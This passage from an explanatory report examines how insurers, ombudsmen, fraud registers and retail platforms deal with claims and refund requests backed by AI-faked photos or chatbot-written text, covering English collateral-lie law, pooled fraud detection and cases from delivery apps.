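The handler then has to check the answer. In 2025 or 2026 a woman with water damage in her flat sent the insurer Protector her builder's quotes in a Word document, because the original format hadn't looked right. Protector treated this as fraud. She supplied the builder's contact details and screenshots of their messages, but Protector produced no evidence that it had contacted the builder. In *DRN-5955441*, the Financial Ombudsman Service's ombudsman found the refusal unfair and ordered Protector to reconsider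 the claim and pay her £500.

In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6214393*, another insurer, Advantage, contacted the companies named on documents it doubted. The utility company had no account for the customer at the address given, and the insurer named on her proof of no-claims discount said the document wasn't genuine. The ombudsman upheld the fraud marker. Advantage was the only insurer that settled its doubts by asking a third party, though each could have.

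The claimant also needs to see the evidence. In August 2020 a woman spilt nail varnish on her bedroom carpet, and she and her husband claimed from RSA. Covid restrictions kept RSA's carpet specialist from visiting, so he worked from the couple's photographs. A forensic expert then concluded that someone had probably poured the varnish rather than knocked it over. RSA refused the claim, cancelled the policy and billed the couple £570 for the investigation. It wouldn't let them read the report, saying that a fraudster could use it to change their story. The dispute was about what the photographs showed, and nobody had suggested that they were fabricated.

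After the consumer magazine Which? contacted RSA, the couple got a copy with the expert's name removed, and RSA eventually gave up the bill. The ombudsman at first backed RSA because only RSA had an expert. The couple then paid £480 for their own expert and filmed themselves recreating the spill. Their expert found that the stain fitted a bottle that spun as it fell, a possibility RSA's expert hadn't mentioned, and RSA stopped contesting the claim.

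In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-3369350* (2022), the ombudsman ordered RSA to pay for the carpet, the report, any increase in premiums and £200 in compensation. The ombudsman would generally expect an insurer to release such a report to the accused person, with rare exceptions such as a pending criminal case. If the insurer worries that the claimant will change their story after seeing the report, it can record their account first. When the evidence is a photograph, the insurer should show the claimant the picture, the part that raised suspicion, and the name and result of any tool, because they can't dispute a score of 0.87 on its own.

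A person who didn't raise the original suspicion should review the file before the insurer accuses anyone, ideally without seeing a detector's score first. This is more important because, according to the claims expert who spoke to Which?, insurers tend to reward fraud teams for saving money. The reviewer should also ask whether illness, memory or language could explain a poor answer. The customer in the laptop case had an undiagnosed condition that affected his memory when UKI interviewed him.

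The last safeguard is an appeal outside the firm. A British insurer is supposed to resolve a complaint within eight weeks, after which the customer can go to the ombudsman for free. Customers can also make a subject access request, which obliges the company to give them most of the information it holds about them.

An appeal may still cost money. The carpet dispute lasted 16 months, and the couple won only after buying an expert report. Many claimants couldn't afford one, and it would make little sense for a £650 bumper. Dutch customers have some protection from the other side's costs. In *Uitspraak 2025-0199* (2025), the Dutch financial complaints body Kifid ruled that an insurer that had failed to prove a car theft was staged couldn't charge the customer for its investigation.

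### What a fraud register entry does

Insurers share the names of people they have found to be dishonest. In Britain they use the Insurance Fraud Register, which the Insurance Fraud Bureau runs, and the National Fraud Database, which belongs to the fraud prevention organisation Cifas and also covers banks and other firms.

The Insurance Fraud Register's *What is the impact of insurance fraud?* sets out the conditions for adding someone to the register. The insurer must be able to show, on the balance of probabilities, that the person intentionally and dishonestly tried to gain something or cause a loss. The insurer must also have acted on the fraud, for example by refusing the claim, and have told the person that fraud was the reason. An entry lasts five years.

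An entry on the register doesn't automatically bar anyone from cover. The register is meant to inform an investigation, and each insurer decides how to use it. Insurers may refuse the person, impose special terms or decline to renew, and loans and mortgages may also be harder to get. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5655707*, the ombudsman accepted that a marker had affected a customer's ability to open a business bank account, but let the marker stand.

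Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* require reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud, and evidence that is "clear, relevant and rigorous", before a member files a case. A conviction isn't necessary. The member must file any case that meets the standard, so a handler who decides that a photograph is fraudulent may be committing the firm to reporting the claimant. The database can hold the information for up to six years, according to Cifas' *Information for consumers*.

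Other countries set different limits. New Zealand's claims register keeps a flagged claim indefinitely, but the insurer must tell the customer before flagging a claim (Insurance Fraud Bureau, *The Insurance Claims Register*). In the Netherlands, Kifid (2023) ordered an insurer to delete an entry about a liability claim because reasonable doubt about how the damage had happened was not strong enough suspicion to justify an entry.

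Dutch insurers made 3,567 entries in their shared external register in 2024, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars' *CBV Factsheet* (2025). Kifid decided twelve disputes about such entries that year, removing four entries and shortening one. Twelve complaints are too few and too self-selected to give an error rate for the whole register, but a third of them led to removal, and people who don't know about an entry can't complain about it.

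Firms don't always make clear whether they have reported someone to a fraud database. The cyclist in the Zurich case said he had asked several times whether Zurich had sent his name to one, and got no answer. Zurich told the ombudsman that it hadn't added him to the Insurance Fraud Register. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5456388*, two customers of the insurer NFU complained that it had put them on both British fraud databases without telling them. NFU had written that it "may share the details" of the matter.

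Someone who disputes an entry has to start with the insurer that made it. If that fails, they can go to the ombudsman or the courts. A successful dispute doesn't always remove the entry. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5818023*, the insurer esure told a customer that it had removed his marker when it hadn't. It offered him £300, which the ombudsman thought reasonable. A claimant who has cleared their name can make a subject access request to the register to check that the entry has gone.

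## Insurance claims

Most photo-based claims never lead to an accusation of fraud. The insurer pays, often without anyone studying the picture, and only a few claims reach an investigator, an expert or a court.

### From the app to the investigator

When a driver sends her insurer three photographs of a dented bumper, software checks them first. If the estimate is below the insurer's limit and nothing looks odd, the insurer may pay her straight away. Screening used to rely on fixed rules, such as flagging any claim made in the first month of a policy. According to PYMNTS's *AI Arms Race Pits Insurers Against Fraudsters*, insurers are moving to systems that estimate how closely a claim resembles known frauds across thousands of variables, and are adding image models that look for traces of AI generation. A claimant can answer a rule about dates by showing when she bought the policy, but a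 score is harder to answer because it may combine several innocent details, such as a new policy, a busy garage and a late-night upload.

Claims that are too large or that score badly go to a handler. Jon Bethell of the broker Verlingue told Insurance Times that claims teams at big insurers handle thousands of claims a week and are so busy that a fake AI receipt in every one would get through. He was describing other companies' teams, and he surely overstated how many fakes they would miss. He also said that a loss adjuster, who assesses damage for the insurer, attends all high-value claims.

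A handler who can't settle a doubt about a claim refers it to the special investigation unit, the insurer's own fraud investigators. The unit can interview the driver, call the garage, look up the car's earlier claims and commission a forensic expert to examine the image file or the bumper. An insurer is unlikely to commission an expert's report over a £650 payment, since the couple with the stained carpet paid £480 for theirs.

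Investigators also have to protect their own evidence. *'Amateurish' AI images a feature of exaggerated claims* reports that Admiral exposed a false injury claim with dashcam footage showing that nobody was in the car. The fraud consultant Matt Gilham told Insurance Times that claimants are starting to challenge insurers' digital evidence as fake. An investigator who records where a clip came from, computes its hash on the day it arrives and keeps the original file can show that nobody at the insurer altered it.

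If the unit concludes that the claim is dishonest, the insurer can repudiate it, meaning formally refuse to pay. This can take a lot of evidence, as a case involving a Newcastle hotel shows. In July 2020, during a Covid lockdown, a cold-water tank in the hotel's attic overflowed. Aviva alleged that someone had caused the flood deliberately and that the owner had supported the claim with false evidence. The High Court rejected the allegation in 2025, as Mondaq's *Fraudulent insurance claim under consideration* explains. A failed valve and two partial blockages were still a plausible cause, and the hotel's money troubles were a weak motive because the policy would have paid only for the damage.

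Aviva didn't have to show who had caused the flood or how, but its evidence had to rule out any other plausible explanation. Few findings about a photograph could do that alone. A detector may flag a picture because the phone's own software sharpened it, and a file may show the wrong date because someone downloaded it. The hotel case became harder to settle because important physical evidence disappeared during the emergency repairs. An insurer that doubts a photograph of a bumper should therefore ask the garage to keep the old bumper.

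### What insurers say they have changed

All the claims professionals in Verisk's survey said their companies had acted against digital media fraud. Insurers' public accounts of what they did are less specific. Aviva uses AI tools under human oversight to flag suspicious claims, according to eWeek's *UK Insurers Face AI-Doctored Claims as Aviva Fraud Hits £233M* (2026). Allianz has helped shape a new vocational qualification in fraud work because skilled staff are scarce.

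Gilham said that organisations had stepped up their checks on images but were still exploring how to validate documents and video. If so, a forged receipt may now face weaker checks than a faked photo of a dent. He added that each new warning system makes more work for teams that already receive fraud alerts from several sources.

In October 2026, executives at ITC Vegas, an insurance technology conference, warned that AI-generated claims were outpacing the industry's defences (Insurance Business, *AI-assisted fraud is surging, and insurers are scrambling to keep up*, 2026). Such conferences attract companies that sell these defences, so the warning deserves some scepticism. However, Australian insurers, who would buy these defences, made the same complaint within a week (Insurance Business, *AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together*, 2026).

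### Pooling claims between insurers

Australia's insurers have responded by sharing information. Andrew Gill, who runs the counter-fraud arm of the Insurance Council of Australia, told a Sydney conference in May 2026 that organised criminals there were "very organised but not particularly sophisticated". They send the same cars, photographs of damage and fake injuries to several insurers and rely on the companies not comparing claims. In the past, someone whose claim was refused would try a competitor the next morning, according to Wood in *Sword of Damocles falls*.

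The council announced a national platform in November 2025 with two technology companies, Shift Technology and EXL. *ICA to build national insurance fraud detection platform* (San Jose, 2025) describes a system through which insurers share fraud patterns, run joint investigations and receive alerts before they pay. It began with motor insurance, and by May, according to Gill, a shared analytics product was spreading to pet, travel and home contents cover. Insurers had found about A$250m of fraud in a year on their own, and the council's cross-industry work had found another A$50m. These are the industry's own estimates, and the fraud that insurers identify isn't always proved.

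One of Gill's examples was a house that lightning had apparently struck 41 times. Investigators discovered this by combining records from several insurers. A company that held only one or two of the claims would have had little reason to doubt them. Pooled records can expose a claimant like this even if every photograph is new and convincing.

A reused photograph is easier to catch, and insurers can do so without sharing the picture itself. Suppose one insurer receives a photograph of a dented bumper in March, and its software sends the picture's numerical fingerprint and the claim number to a shared system. In June, a second insurer receives the same photograph with a different number plate edited in. The two fingerprints still nearly match, so the system alerts both insurers, and their investigators compare the claims.

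A bigger pool also produces more accidental matches. Suppose two unrelated photographs have a one in ten million chance of matching. An insurer that compares each new picture with 200,000 stored ones will get an accidental match about once in every 50 pictures. In a national pool of five million, the rate would be about one for every two pictures. The operator has to either set a stricter threshold, which lets more altered copies through, or have people check the matches.

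Even a true match may have an innocent explanation. After a collision, both drivers' insurers can legitimately receive the same photographs, and a householder may report one leak to both a buildings insurer and a contents insurer.

British insurers have fraud registers, which list people whom a company has already found dishonest. An intelligence platform can also hold untested suspicions. Verisk's *Connecting the dots* describes one that Verisk and the investigators' group IFIG have launched for the British market. The Association of British Insurers evidently thinks insurers could share more. Purvis (2026), in *Are insurers doing enough to share intelligence to combat fraud?*, raises the question on its behalf because criminals increasingly work across sectors and borders.

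Insurers have often cited privacy law as their reason for not sharing data. Gill disagrees, arguing that Australia's Privacy Act provides the framework for insurers to talk to each other. European data protection law also leaves room for sharing, since it recognises fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as the processing is strictly necessary. An insurer can therefore justify sharing a fingerprint and a claim number more easily than photographs of the inside of someone's home. The Australian platform limits access by job role, encrypts the data and uses what San Jose calls privacy-preserving methods. These controls protect the data from outsiders, but they don't help an honest claimant if one insurer gives the others wrong information about them.

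### An honest claim with a false picture

Some claimants fake evidence of a real loss. English law has long treated fraudulent claims severely. In 1866 a judge told a jury that a man who claimed for more than he had lost in a fire could recover nothing. Section 12 of the *Insurance Act 2015* put this rule into statute. The insurer need not pay a fraudulent claim, can recover anything it has already paid on it, and can treat the policy as having ended at the time of the fraudulent act, without refunding the premium.

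The date of the fraud affects the customer's other claims. The Act's explanatory notes give the example of someone who makes a genuine claim in January and adds an invented item to it in March. The insurer can end the policy from March. It must still pay for a separate accident in February, but not for one in April.

The Act leaves the definition of a fraudulent claim to the courts. The leading case is *Versloot Dredging BV v HDI Gerling Industrie Versicherung AG* (2016), which the UK Supreme Court decided shortly before the Act came into force. In January 2010 seawater flooded the engine room of a cargo ship, the *DC Merwestone*, and wrecked the main engine. One of the ship's managers, frustrated by the insurers' delay, told their solicitors that the crew had reported hearing an alarm at about noon. The crew hadn't told him this, but he thought the story plausible and hoped that it would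 speed up payment by drawing attention away from defects in the ship.

The lie turned out to have no bearing on whether the policy covered the flood. The trial judge nevertheless held that the owners had forfeited their whole claim of about €3.2m by telling it, although he thought the result disproportionately harsh. The Supreme Court reversed the decision by four to one. Lord Sumption, who gave the lead judgment, called the manager's story a collateral lie, meaning one that proves irrelevant to the customer's right to be paid. A customer who exaggerates a claim is trying to get money that the insurer doesn't owe, and so forfeits even the honest part, whereas a customer who tells a collateral lie seeks only what the insurer already owed. Courts decide whether a lie was irrelevant from the facts they find at trial, whatever the insurer believed when it heard the lie.

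Suppose the driver really did hit the bollard and the bumper repair costs £900, of which the insurer owes £650 after her excess. She uses an image model to deepen the dent in her photo, and the insurer's software prices the repair at £1,500. A court would probably call this exaggeration even if she never typed a figure, because the altered picture raised the estimate. She would then lose the £650 as well as the extra £600.

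She might instead send the altered picture with the garage's accurate £900 quotation, because she feared that a shallow dent would look too trivial to pay for. She would then be claiming only what the policy owed her, so the picture would probably count as a collateral lie.

Burge, writing as Allianz's head of counter fraud, notes in *Insurance fraud* that courts tolerate some haggling and treat an inflated figure as an opening bid in a negotiation. It would be hard to defend a photo edited to deepen a dent in the same way, because the photo misstates a fact about the car and not just an opinion about the price.

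If the garage has already fitted a new bumper and the driver never photographed the dent, she might describe it to an image model and send the result as her own picture from the car park. The whole image is false, but *Versloot* suggests that she keeps her claim if it shows a dent of the right size and she asks for the right amount. She can lose the entire claim for deepening the dent in an otherwise real photograph, because the test is whether the false part affects what the insurer owes.

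The driver with the generated picture still has to prove that the dent existed, and the picture can't prove it. A judge who knows about the picture is also unlikely to take her word. She needs the garage's invoice, the old bumper or footage from the car park. If any of these shows that the dent was older than the policy, she had no valid claim.

An Indian High Court reached a similar result in 2025. An insurer had refused to pay for machinery after a fire in June 2000 because the invoices for it were fake. The court held that fake invoices of this kind were a collateral lie and that the insurer had to pay, according to The Tribune's *Collateral lies cannot sink genuine insurance claims*. Officials had inspected the premises before the insurer accepted the premium, so the insured company could establish its loss without the invoices.

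The argument for a harsher rule is that the current one gives claimants an incentive to lie. A claimant with a real dent who fakes a picture gets paid sooner if the fake works, and under *Versloot* still gets paid if it fails. According to the court's press summary, Lord Mance, who dissented, would have made her forfeit the claim if the lie had significantly improved her prospects when she told it. His test suits a claims department better, because the handler has to decide long before any trial. Under the majority's test, an insurer that proves a picture false but investigates no further may later learn that it owed the money.

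Lord Hughes answered that a liar who is found out suffers in other ways. For example, a court can make her pay some of the legal costs, as Keoghs' *Versloot* explains. Nobody knows how many people the threat of forfeiture deters. Lord Sumption accepted that the complaint about thin evidence had some force, but thought that judges can rarely measure such effects.

### Policy wording and other countries' rules

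Insurers can try to restore the harsher rule by contract. After the judgment, the law firm CMS raised this option in *Insurance: genuine claim will not be forfeit where supported by 'collateral lie'*, but warned that customers might challenge such clauses as unreasonable. Aviva's policy for the Newcastle hotel let it refuse a claim if anyone provided "fraudulent evidence" in support. The judge in the hotel's case thought such a clause should apply only to a lie that directly relates to the claim, is meant to improve the customer's prospects and could, if believed, improve them significantly. His remarks don't bind later courts, because he had already found that Aviva hadn't proved any fraud.

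The driver's generated picture could meet all three conditions if it was the only evidence she sent. It would probably not meet the last one if an engineer had already measured the dent. However, the hotel was a business, and consumers have more protection. Section 15 of the Insurance Act cancels any term that leaves a consumer worse off than the Act's own rules on fraudulent claims. Courts have not yet settled whether section 15 invalidates a clause about collateral lies.

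New York is stricter in several respects. Its penal law makes it a crime to knowingly lie to an insurer in a claim, and its insurance law requires insurers to report suspected fraud to the state. American property policies also commonly provide that the "entire policy shall be void" if the customer intentionally misrepresents a material fact or makes a false statement in connection with a claim, as Debevoise notes. Taken literally, that wording could apply to a generated picture of a real dent, and it could end the cover altogether, whereas English law ends it only from the time of the fraudulent act. In practice, insurers weigh the risk that a claimant with a genuine loss will sue them for acting in bad faith. Some still deny the whole claim as a deterrent when the signs of fraud are strong, and they consider going to the police over repeated fraud or signs of organised crime.

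Section 56 of Australia's Insurance Contracts Act gives a court some room to separate the honest part of a claim from the fraudulent part. In doing so, the court has to consider the need to deter fraud, according to Colin Biggers & Paisley's *Insurers should consider effect of the Versloot decision on marine insurance*.

### Claims written with a chatbot

Many claimants now ask a chatbot to help write their claims. In November 2026, Karl Parr, a claims director at Axa, warned that AI-assisted claims risk making fraud seem normal (Hughes, 2026, *Axa's Parr warns AI-assisted claims risk normalising fraud*). A day later, Hughes argued in her column *How ChatGPT is turning honest claimants into insurance fraudsters* (2026) that insurers and technology providers both have a duty to act.

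The driver types two lines about the bollard and asks a chatbot for a stronger version. The new draft mentions a cracked bumper and a faulty parking sensor, because those often accompany such a dent. If she reads it, knows that the sensor works and sends it anyway, she has claimed for damage that didn't happen. If she sends it unread, her position is less clear. English courts count a statement as fraudulent if the person making it didn't care whether it was true, so "the chatbot wrote it" is a poor defence if she never looked. If she skimmed the draft and honestly believed it, she was careless but not fraudulent.

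Some invented details wouldn't affect the payment. If the rain in the draft is invented and the weather doesn't affect the cover, that detail is at most a collateral lie. It could still harm her, because a handler who checks the weather records will start to wonder about the dent.

The insurer Admiral says that "many don't realise that exaggerating claims is a type of fraud". In its poll, a quarter of people had been tempted to inflate a claim, and only 19% said that fear of legal consequences would discourage them most. Not knowing that exaggeration is fraud doesn't excuse a claimant who knows that the sensor works, but this confusion suggests that a plain warning at the right moment would help. The app could show the driver each item of damage before she submits the claim and ask her to confirm that she has seen it herself.

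Software can estimate whether an AI model wrote a claim's text, and Insurance Times lists this among the ways AI can help fight fraud. Such an estimate is a weak reason to suspect anyone. People who write poorly, are working in a second language or are upset after a burglary have good reasons to use a chatbot, and they may use one to describe a loss accurately. A handler learns more by phoning the claimant and asking them to describe the damage in their own words.

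Chatbots can also help deliberate fraudsters, though their makers have set some limits. According to Verisk's *Fraud in the age of gen AI*, when Verisk staff asked ChatGPT how insurers detect fraud, it described document checks, image analysis and data sources at length, but it refused when they asked how to get past those defences.

### Prosecutions

By December 2026 no insurance fraud conviction appeared to have depended on an AI-made image. Britain has had a specialist police unit for insurance fraud since 2012, according to Rainey and Walsh's *Remedies for fraudulent claims under the Insurance Act 2015*, so the absence of such cases isn't due to a lack of specialist police. A criminal court must be sure of guilt, which is a higher standard than the balance of probabilities an insurer must meet to refuse a claim. Once the insurer has refused to pay for a faked £650 dent, the police have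 little reason to spend weeks on it.

Australia's recent success with prosecutions came from combining claims. Gill said police there used to turn away insurers with a single suspicious case but now take up files assembled from several companies. An earlier operation he led, into fraud in compulsory motor injury insurance, sent 21 people to prison, including lawyers, doctors and physiotherapists. There were no reports of AI-made pictures in that case.

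The first conviction over an AI-made image will probably rest on evidence other than the image. Police who seize a claimant's phone may find the original photo, showing no damage, or the prompt used to alter it. Either would be far harder to explain away than a score from an AI-image detector.

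## Refunds from delivery apps, shops and marketplaces

Refund requests usually involve much less money than insurance claims, and hardly any reach an investigator. A support worker or a program reads the buyer's complaint, perhaps looks at a picture, and decides within minutes whether to give a refund. The buyer often keeps the goods as well.

### Why platforms don't ask for the goods back

Suppose a £10 plate arrives cracked, and getting it back would cost the merchant £3.50 in postage and £1.50 for someone to open the parcel. The merchant couldn't sell the cracked plate, so it would save £5 by letting the buyer throw the plate away.

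A return rule deters people whose plate is intact, because they would have to post it back to get the money. If the rule stopped every false claim, it would save £10 on each one and add £5 to the cost of each honest claim, so it would pay for itself only if more than a third of claims were false. For the £40 lamp, with the same return costs, the threshold would be about one in nine. This is a good reason for a platform to require returns only above a certain price.

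Platforms also compete for buyers, who like quick refunds. In a survey by the fraud prevention company Forter, 16% of consumers had stopped shopping with brands that tightened their refund rules, according to The Daily Dot's *Food stamps ain’t coming next month*. However, 68% thought retailers' refund and return policies were too easy to abuse.

Almost all large platforms now give some refunds without requiring a return. *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, the interview study by Shuning Zhang and colleagues, also compares the policies of 14 platforms, including Amazon, eBay, Walmart, Temu and Taobao, all of which allow refunds without return in some cases. Amazon, TikTok Shop and three others decide partly by price, while Taobao, JD and Dewu decide by the customer's record. The delivery app Meituan considers the type of goods, such as whether they are perishable. Five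 platforms, including Temu and eBay, don't disclose their criteria.

### The platform decides and the merchant pays

Chinese merchants run their own storefronts on platforms such as Taobao and Pinduoduo, but the platform receives the buyer's payment and monitors the chat between buyer and merchant. Certain keywords in the buyer's messages can trigger software that often approves the refund. One seller of make-up brushes told Zhang and colleagues that the platform sometimes refunds a buyer after a single exchange, before the shop knows about the complaint. If the goods are later returned undamaged, the merchant will struggle to recover the money because the platform has closed the case.

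A fruit merchant in the study makes about one yuan of profit per order. If she has to refund a 20-yuan order, she loses the 19 yuan she spent on the fruit and its delivery, as much as she earns from 19 other orders. If she had to refund one order in twenty, she would make no profit.

The platform can reply that merchants also benefit from its policy, because quick refunds attract customers and save merchants the cost of returns. Many merchants would probably make the same choice for a £10 plate. They object because they can't opt out, even when they know something about the goods or the buyer that the platform doesn't.

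Platforms cover some losses that would otherwise fall on merchants. An after-sales worker for Taobao said the platform approves almost all requests for refunds without return up to 20 yuan, a little over £2, and called these refunds "our internal loss". Zomato also pays for many of the disputes it can't settle. A platform that pays for its own mistakes has more reason to look for fabricated evidence, although on a £2 order even a brief staff check would cost more than the refund.

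### What the Chinese interviewees described

Zhang and colleagues interviewed 29 people for about 48 minutes each. Seventeen had worked for merchants that sold goods from fruit to furniture, 13 had worked for platforms, and one person had worked for both. The researchers sorted the attacks into four phases of a transaction.

| Phase | What attackers do | How AI helps |
|---|---|---|
| Before shipping | Open many accounts with grey-market phone numbers, order enough to earn a bulk discount, then refund most of the order | Invents shopping histories that make the accounts look ordinary |
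| Dispute | Send pictures of damage, or forged chats in which the merchant agrees to a refund | Makes believable defects on request |
| Return | Get the refund before the parcel arrives, then send back a counterfeit or have the courier reroute the parcel to them | Makes pictures that a platform's chatbot accepts as proof of a fault |
| Communication | Threaten bad reviews or complaints to regulators, or collect one refund over WeChat and another on the platform | Supplies fabricated pictures to publish |

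Only some of this depends on AI. Rerouting a parcel only requires a platform that pays too early, and people were exploiting discounts long before image generators existed. AI mainly makes the dispute phase easier. A seller of bags and craft materials said buyers lose nothing by sending a fake picture, because they still have the goods if the claim fails.

People can also exploit small automatic refunds by splitting a fraud into several claims. If the buyer who used one photograph against four shops had asked each for 20 yuan, each shop would have seen only one complaint from that buyer, and all four claims could have passed without human review. A person might have reviewed a single claim for 80 yuan.

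When merchants doubt a picture, they often ask for a video. An electronics seller said that most buyers decline to provide an unboxing video. Other buyers say they have already thrown the item away. Some merchants offer an exchange or a return instead and become suspicious if the buyer insists on money.

Refusing to send a video or return an item is weak evidence of fraud because honest buyers refuse too. Few people film themselves opening a £5 parcel, and someone with a broken plate may not want to queue at a post office to return it. Suppose 5% of claims are false, and 90% of dishonest buyers and 60% of honest ones refuse to send a video. A refusal then raises the chance that the claim is false from 5% to only about 7%.

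A platform worker who handled footwear said that people who are asked for several more pictures and videos usually can't fabricate them. This may be out of date because video generators have improved quickly, but a dishonest buyer still has to make all the pictures and videos consistent with each other.

### Why merchants seldom fight a refund

The study groups the obstacles to stopping this fraud into technical, procedural and economic ones. On the technical side, merchants and platform workers have few tools made for the job, so they ask colleagues, zoom in with Photoshop or ask a general-purpose AI model about the picture. A general merchandise seller said that his shop's detection tools mainly look for watermarks, so they find nothing once someone has removed them. Many sellers also have no record of the goods before dispatch. A furniture shop can film a table before packing it, but a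 video of a ripe durian proves little about its condition three days later.

Platforms' rules make it harder for merchants to contest refund claims. If workers can't find a problem with a claim, they approve it by default. Some platforms expect merchants to reply within minutes and lower their score if they don't. Platforms also penalise merchants for negative language in chats, so some sellers send a smiley face when they are angry. Evidence standards vary. According to one merchant, one platform asks for pictures or a video, the order number and the outer box, while another refunds buyers who simply say that the item is broken.

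Fighting a claim often costs a merchant more than the claim is worth. Twelve of the 17 merchants said that gathering evidence is a far greater burden for them than making a claim is for the buyer. Eleven worked to protect their ratings, often by paying buyers who threatened bad reviews. A toy seller recovered 50 yuan only after the media took up her case. Platform staff have little reason to help, since some earn a bonus for responding quickly and none described a reward for catching fraud.

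A better detector would solve only part of the problem. It wouldn't help the fruit merchant if the platform had already refunded the buyer, and a merchant who feared a bad review might still pay after proving that the picture was fake. Giving merchants an hour to object before an automatic refund would probably help more, at least for goods expensive enough to justify the delay.

### What nobody knows about frequency

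The interviews can't show how common this fraud is, because Zhang and colleagues looked for people who had dealt with it. The 12 merchants out of 17 are people with a complaint, not a count of false claims. The interviewees also relied on memory. They can't have counted fakes that fooled them, and they may have counted honest buyers whose pictures looked odd. The researchers didn't interview any buyers.

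Other figures have similar problems. The study cites a survey in which 57% of merchants worldwide said refund and policy abuse had risen over the past year, but this counts any increase, however small. It also cites news reports that about half of merchants' appeals concern improper refunds, but this measures what merchants object to, not how many refunds are improper. Forter found that 52% of British consumers and 45% of American ones admitted abusing a retailer's policies within a year, but this could include wearing a dress once and returning it.

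In Britain, the food safety consultancy Food Alert says it has handled manipulated pictures and AI-written complaints. Confirmed cases remain "relatively rare", according to BakeryandSnacks' *Deepfake food fraud threatens global brands* (2026). This assessment is more credible than most warnings because Food Alert advises businesses on such complaints and would gain if the problem were bigger. But it covers only confirmed cases, and a kitchen can seldom verify a complaint about a meal that the customer has eaten or thrown away.

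A large platform could measure its rate of false claims better than any survey can. It could pick one claim in 200 at random, refund the buyer at once, and send a courier to collect the item at the platform's expense. Honest buyers would have less reason to refuse because the refund wouldn't depend on the collection. Some dishonest buyers would say they had thrown the item away, so the measured rate would be a minimum.

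### Flies, melted cakes and raw burgers

Photographs matter more in food delivery than in most other trades because the kitchen, the rider and the customer each see only part of what happens to a meal. In a podcast interview released in January 2026, Zomato's Deepinder Goyal discussed AI-made images of flies and smashed cakes. He also described customers who put their own hair in a meal, which requires no AI. Outlook Business' *Inside Zomato's Karma Score* reports that he added that most users are honest.

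He noticed the cakes because complaints rose suddenly although nothing about delivery had changed. It is unclear what his figure for the rise means. NDTV quotes him as saying "suddenly, 5 per cent cake smashes", which sounds like one cake in twenty, but Munene, in *Zomato Says AI-Generated Photos are Driving a New Refund Fraud Challenge*, reports a 5% increase in complaints. If customers had been complaining about 1,000 cakes a week, a 5% increase would be only 50 more, which a spell of hot weather could explain.

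When Zomato bears the loss in a dispute, it refunds the customer and lets the rider keep working. This keeps riders from losing work over fabricated pictures, but it also means customers often get refunds for false claims.

In November 2025, a Mumbai bakery called Dessert Therapy caught a refund claim that used an AI-generated photo. A customer wanted 1,820 rupees back on a 2,500-rupee chocolate cake that had supposedly melted. The owner, Harsh Shah, knew that this cake doesn't tend to melt, and he noticed that the strawberries in the photo weren't the kind he uses, a detail the delivery app's staff couldn't have known. He told Bhardwaj (2025), in *Food firms take note of rising AI-generated images for refund*, that the customer might have received some compensation anyway because the app didn't catch the fraud. He said delivery apps want to settle complaints quickly, and most of the conversation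 is by text and starts with a chatbot.

In the United States, people have boasted on social media about getting refunds by editing photos of their meals. One user posted a photo of a cooked burger beside a version altered to look raw inside, and said that DoorDash had refunded it in full. Another posted a screenshot in which DoorDash appeared to grant credit for a meal doctored in Photoshop. The Daily Dot relied on the posters' own accounts, and the screenshot could also be fake. It also reports the opposite mistake, in which DoorDash refused to refund a customer who sent four photographs of a squirrel eating the fries from her McDonald's delivery, perhaps because the scene looked absurd.

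According to BakeryandSnacks, The Times reported in 2026 that customers in Britain had used manipulated pictures of undercooked burgers, mould and foreign objects to seek refunds from Deliveroo, Uber Eats and Just Eat. Food Safety News' *AI being used to file fake food complaints, says Food Alert* (2026) reports that Food Alert has seen fake complaints about the same three kinds of defect across the UK.

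Food Alert considers AI-written letters a bigger trend than pictures. A customer who disagrees with the outcome of a complaint sends an email that quotes legislation and threatens to report the restaurant to the authorities. Even if the complaint is invented, a report can lead to an inspection that finds an unrelated fault. A restaurant that loses a good hygiene rating usually has to pay for a new inspection, which costs £219.95 on average (Clark, 2026, *Why AI food fraud is becoming a growing risk for small restaurants*), so many owners would rather refund £20.

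Honest customers also use chatbots to write complaints, and some of them really are ill. Annabel Kyle, Food Alert's technical director, advises businesses to take every report seriously. A restaurant can do this without paying at once by asking for the order number and the time of the meal, then checking what else the kitchen sent out that evening and whether anyone else complained.

Kyle also says that British law doesn't cover making such pictures, apart from sexual ones. Making a picture of a raw burger may be lawful, but sending it to get a refund is an offence under the Fraud Act 2006, which prohibits dishonestly making a false statement for gain, whatever tool produced it. Restaurants lack protection mainly because the police are unlikely to investigate a false claim for a £15 meal.

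### Small shops and a courier

The sellers who expose fabricated pictures are often small, such as the Los Angeles pizzeria with the burnt pizza. Another is a Dubai café that said in October 2026 that a customer had used an AI-made photograph to claim a refund for a delivery (Husain, 2026, *Dubai café says customer used AI to fake a food delivery disaster*). Around China's Double 11 shopping festival in November 2025, several shop owners complained of AI-made photographs of damaged goods (Lu, *China consumers use AI to alter product photos, claim refunds*). The pictures showed spoiled fruit and rusty toothbrushes, and sellers often disproved the claims with videos or AI detection tools (NDTV, *Chinese Consumers Use AI To Fake Damaged Goods And Claim Refunds*).

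Owners of small shops may be better at spotting fake pictures because they know their goods and read the complaints themselves. They also have more reason to publicise a case, which makes them look like the main victims. A large chain that receives the same pictures may never notice, or may write off the loss without telling anyone.

In the best-documented case, a seafood seller in Jiangsu province, surnamed Gao, sold eight live crabs to a buyer who claimed on 18 November 2025 that six had arrived dead. The buyer sent photographs and videos, and Gao refunded 195 yuan (about $27), according to *Police punish shopper after AI video used in fake crab claim* (Li, 2025). Gao then noticed that the photographs and videos showed different numbers of male and female crabs. She shared her doubts online, and the police investigated. They found that the buyer had used AI, detained the buyer for eight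 days and recovered the money (China Daily, 2025).

Gao had paid after the buyer supplied the video that merchants often ask for. She discovered the fraud by checking a detail between two pieces of evidence, much as the reviewers of forged bank statements caught only the numbers that disagreed. A seller of identical phone cases would have had no such detail to compare.

Couriers can also fabricate evidence against customers. A DoorDash driver in Austin, Texas, accepted an order, immediately marked it as delivered and sent an AI-made picture of the food at the customer's front door. The customer, Byrne Hobart, posted the picture online beside a photograph of his real door, which looked nothing like it. DoorDash banned the driver permanently and gave Hobart a refund and credit, according to *A DoorDash Driver Was Fired for Using AI to Fake Food Delivery* (Small, 2026).

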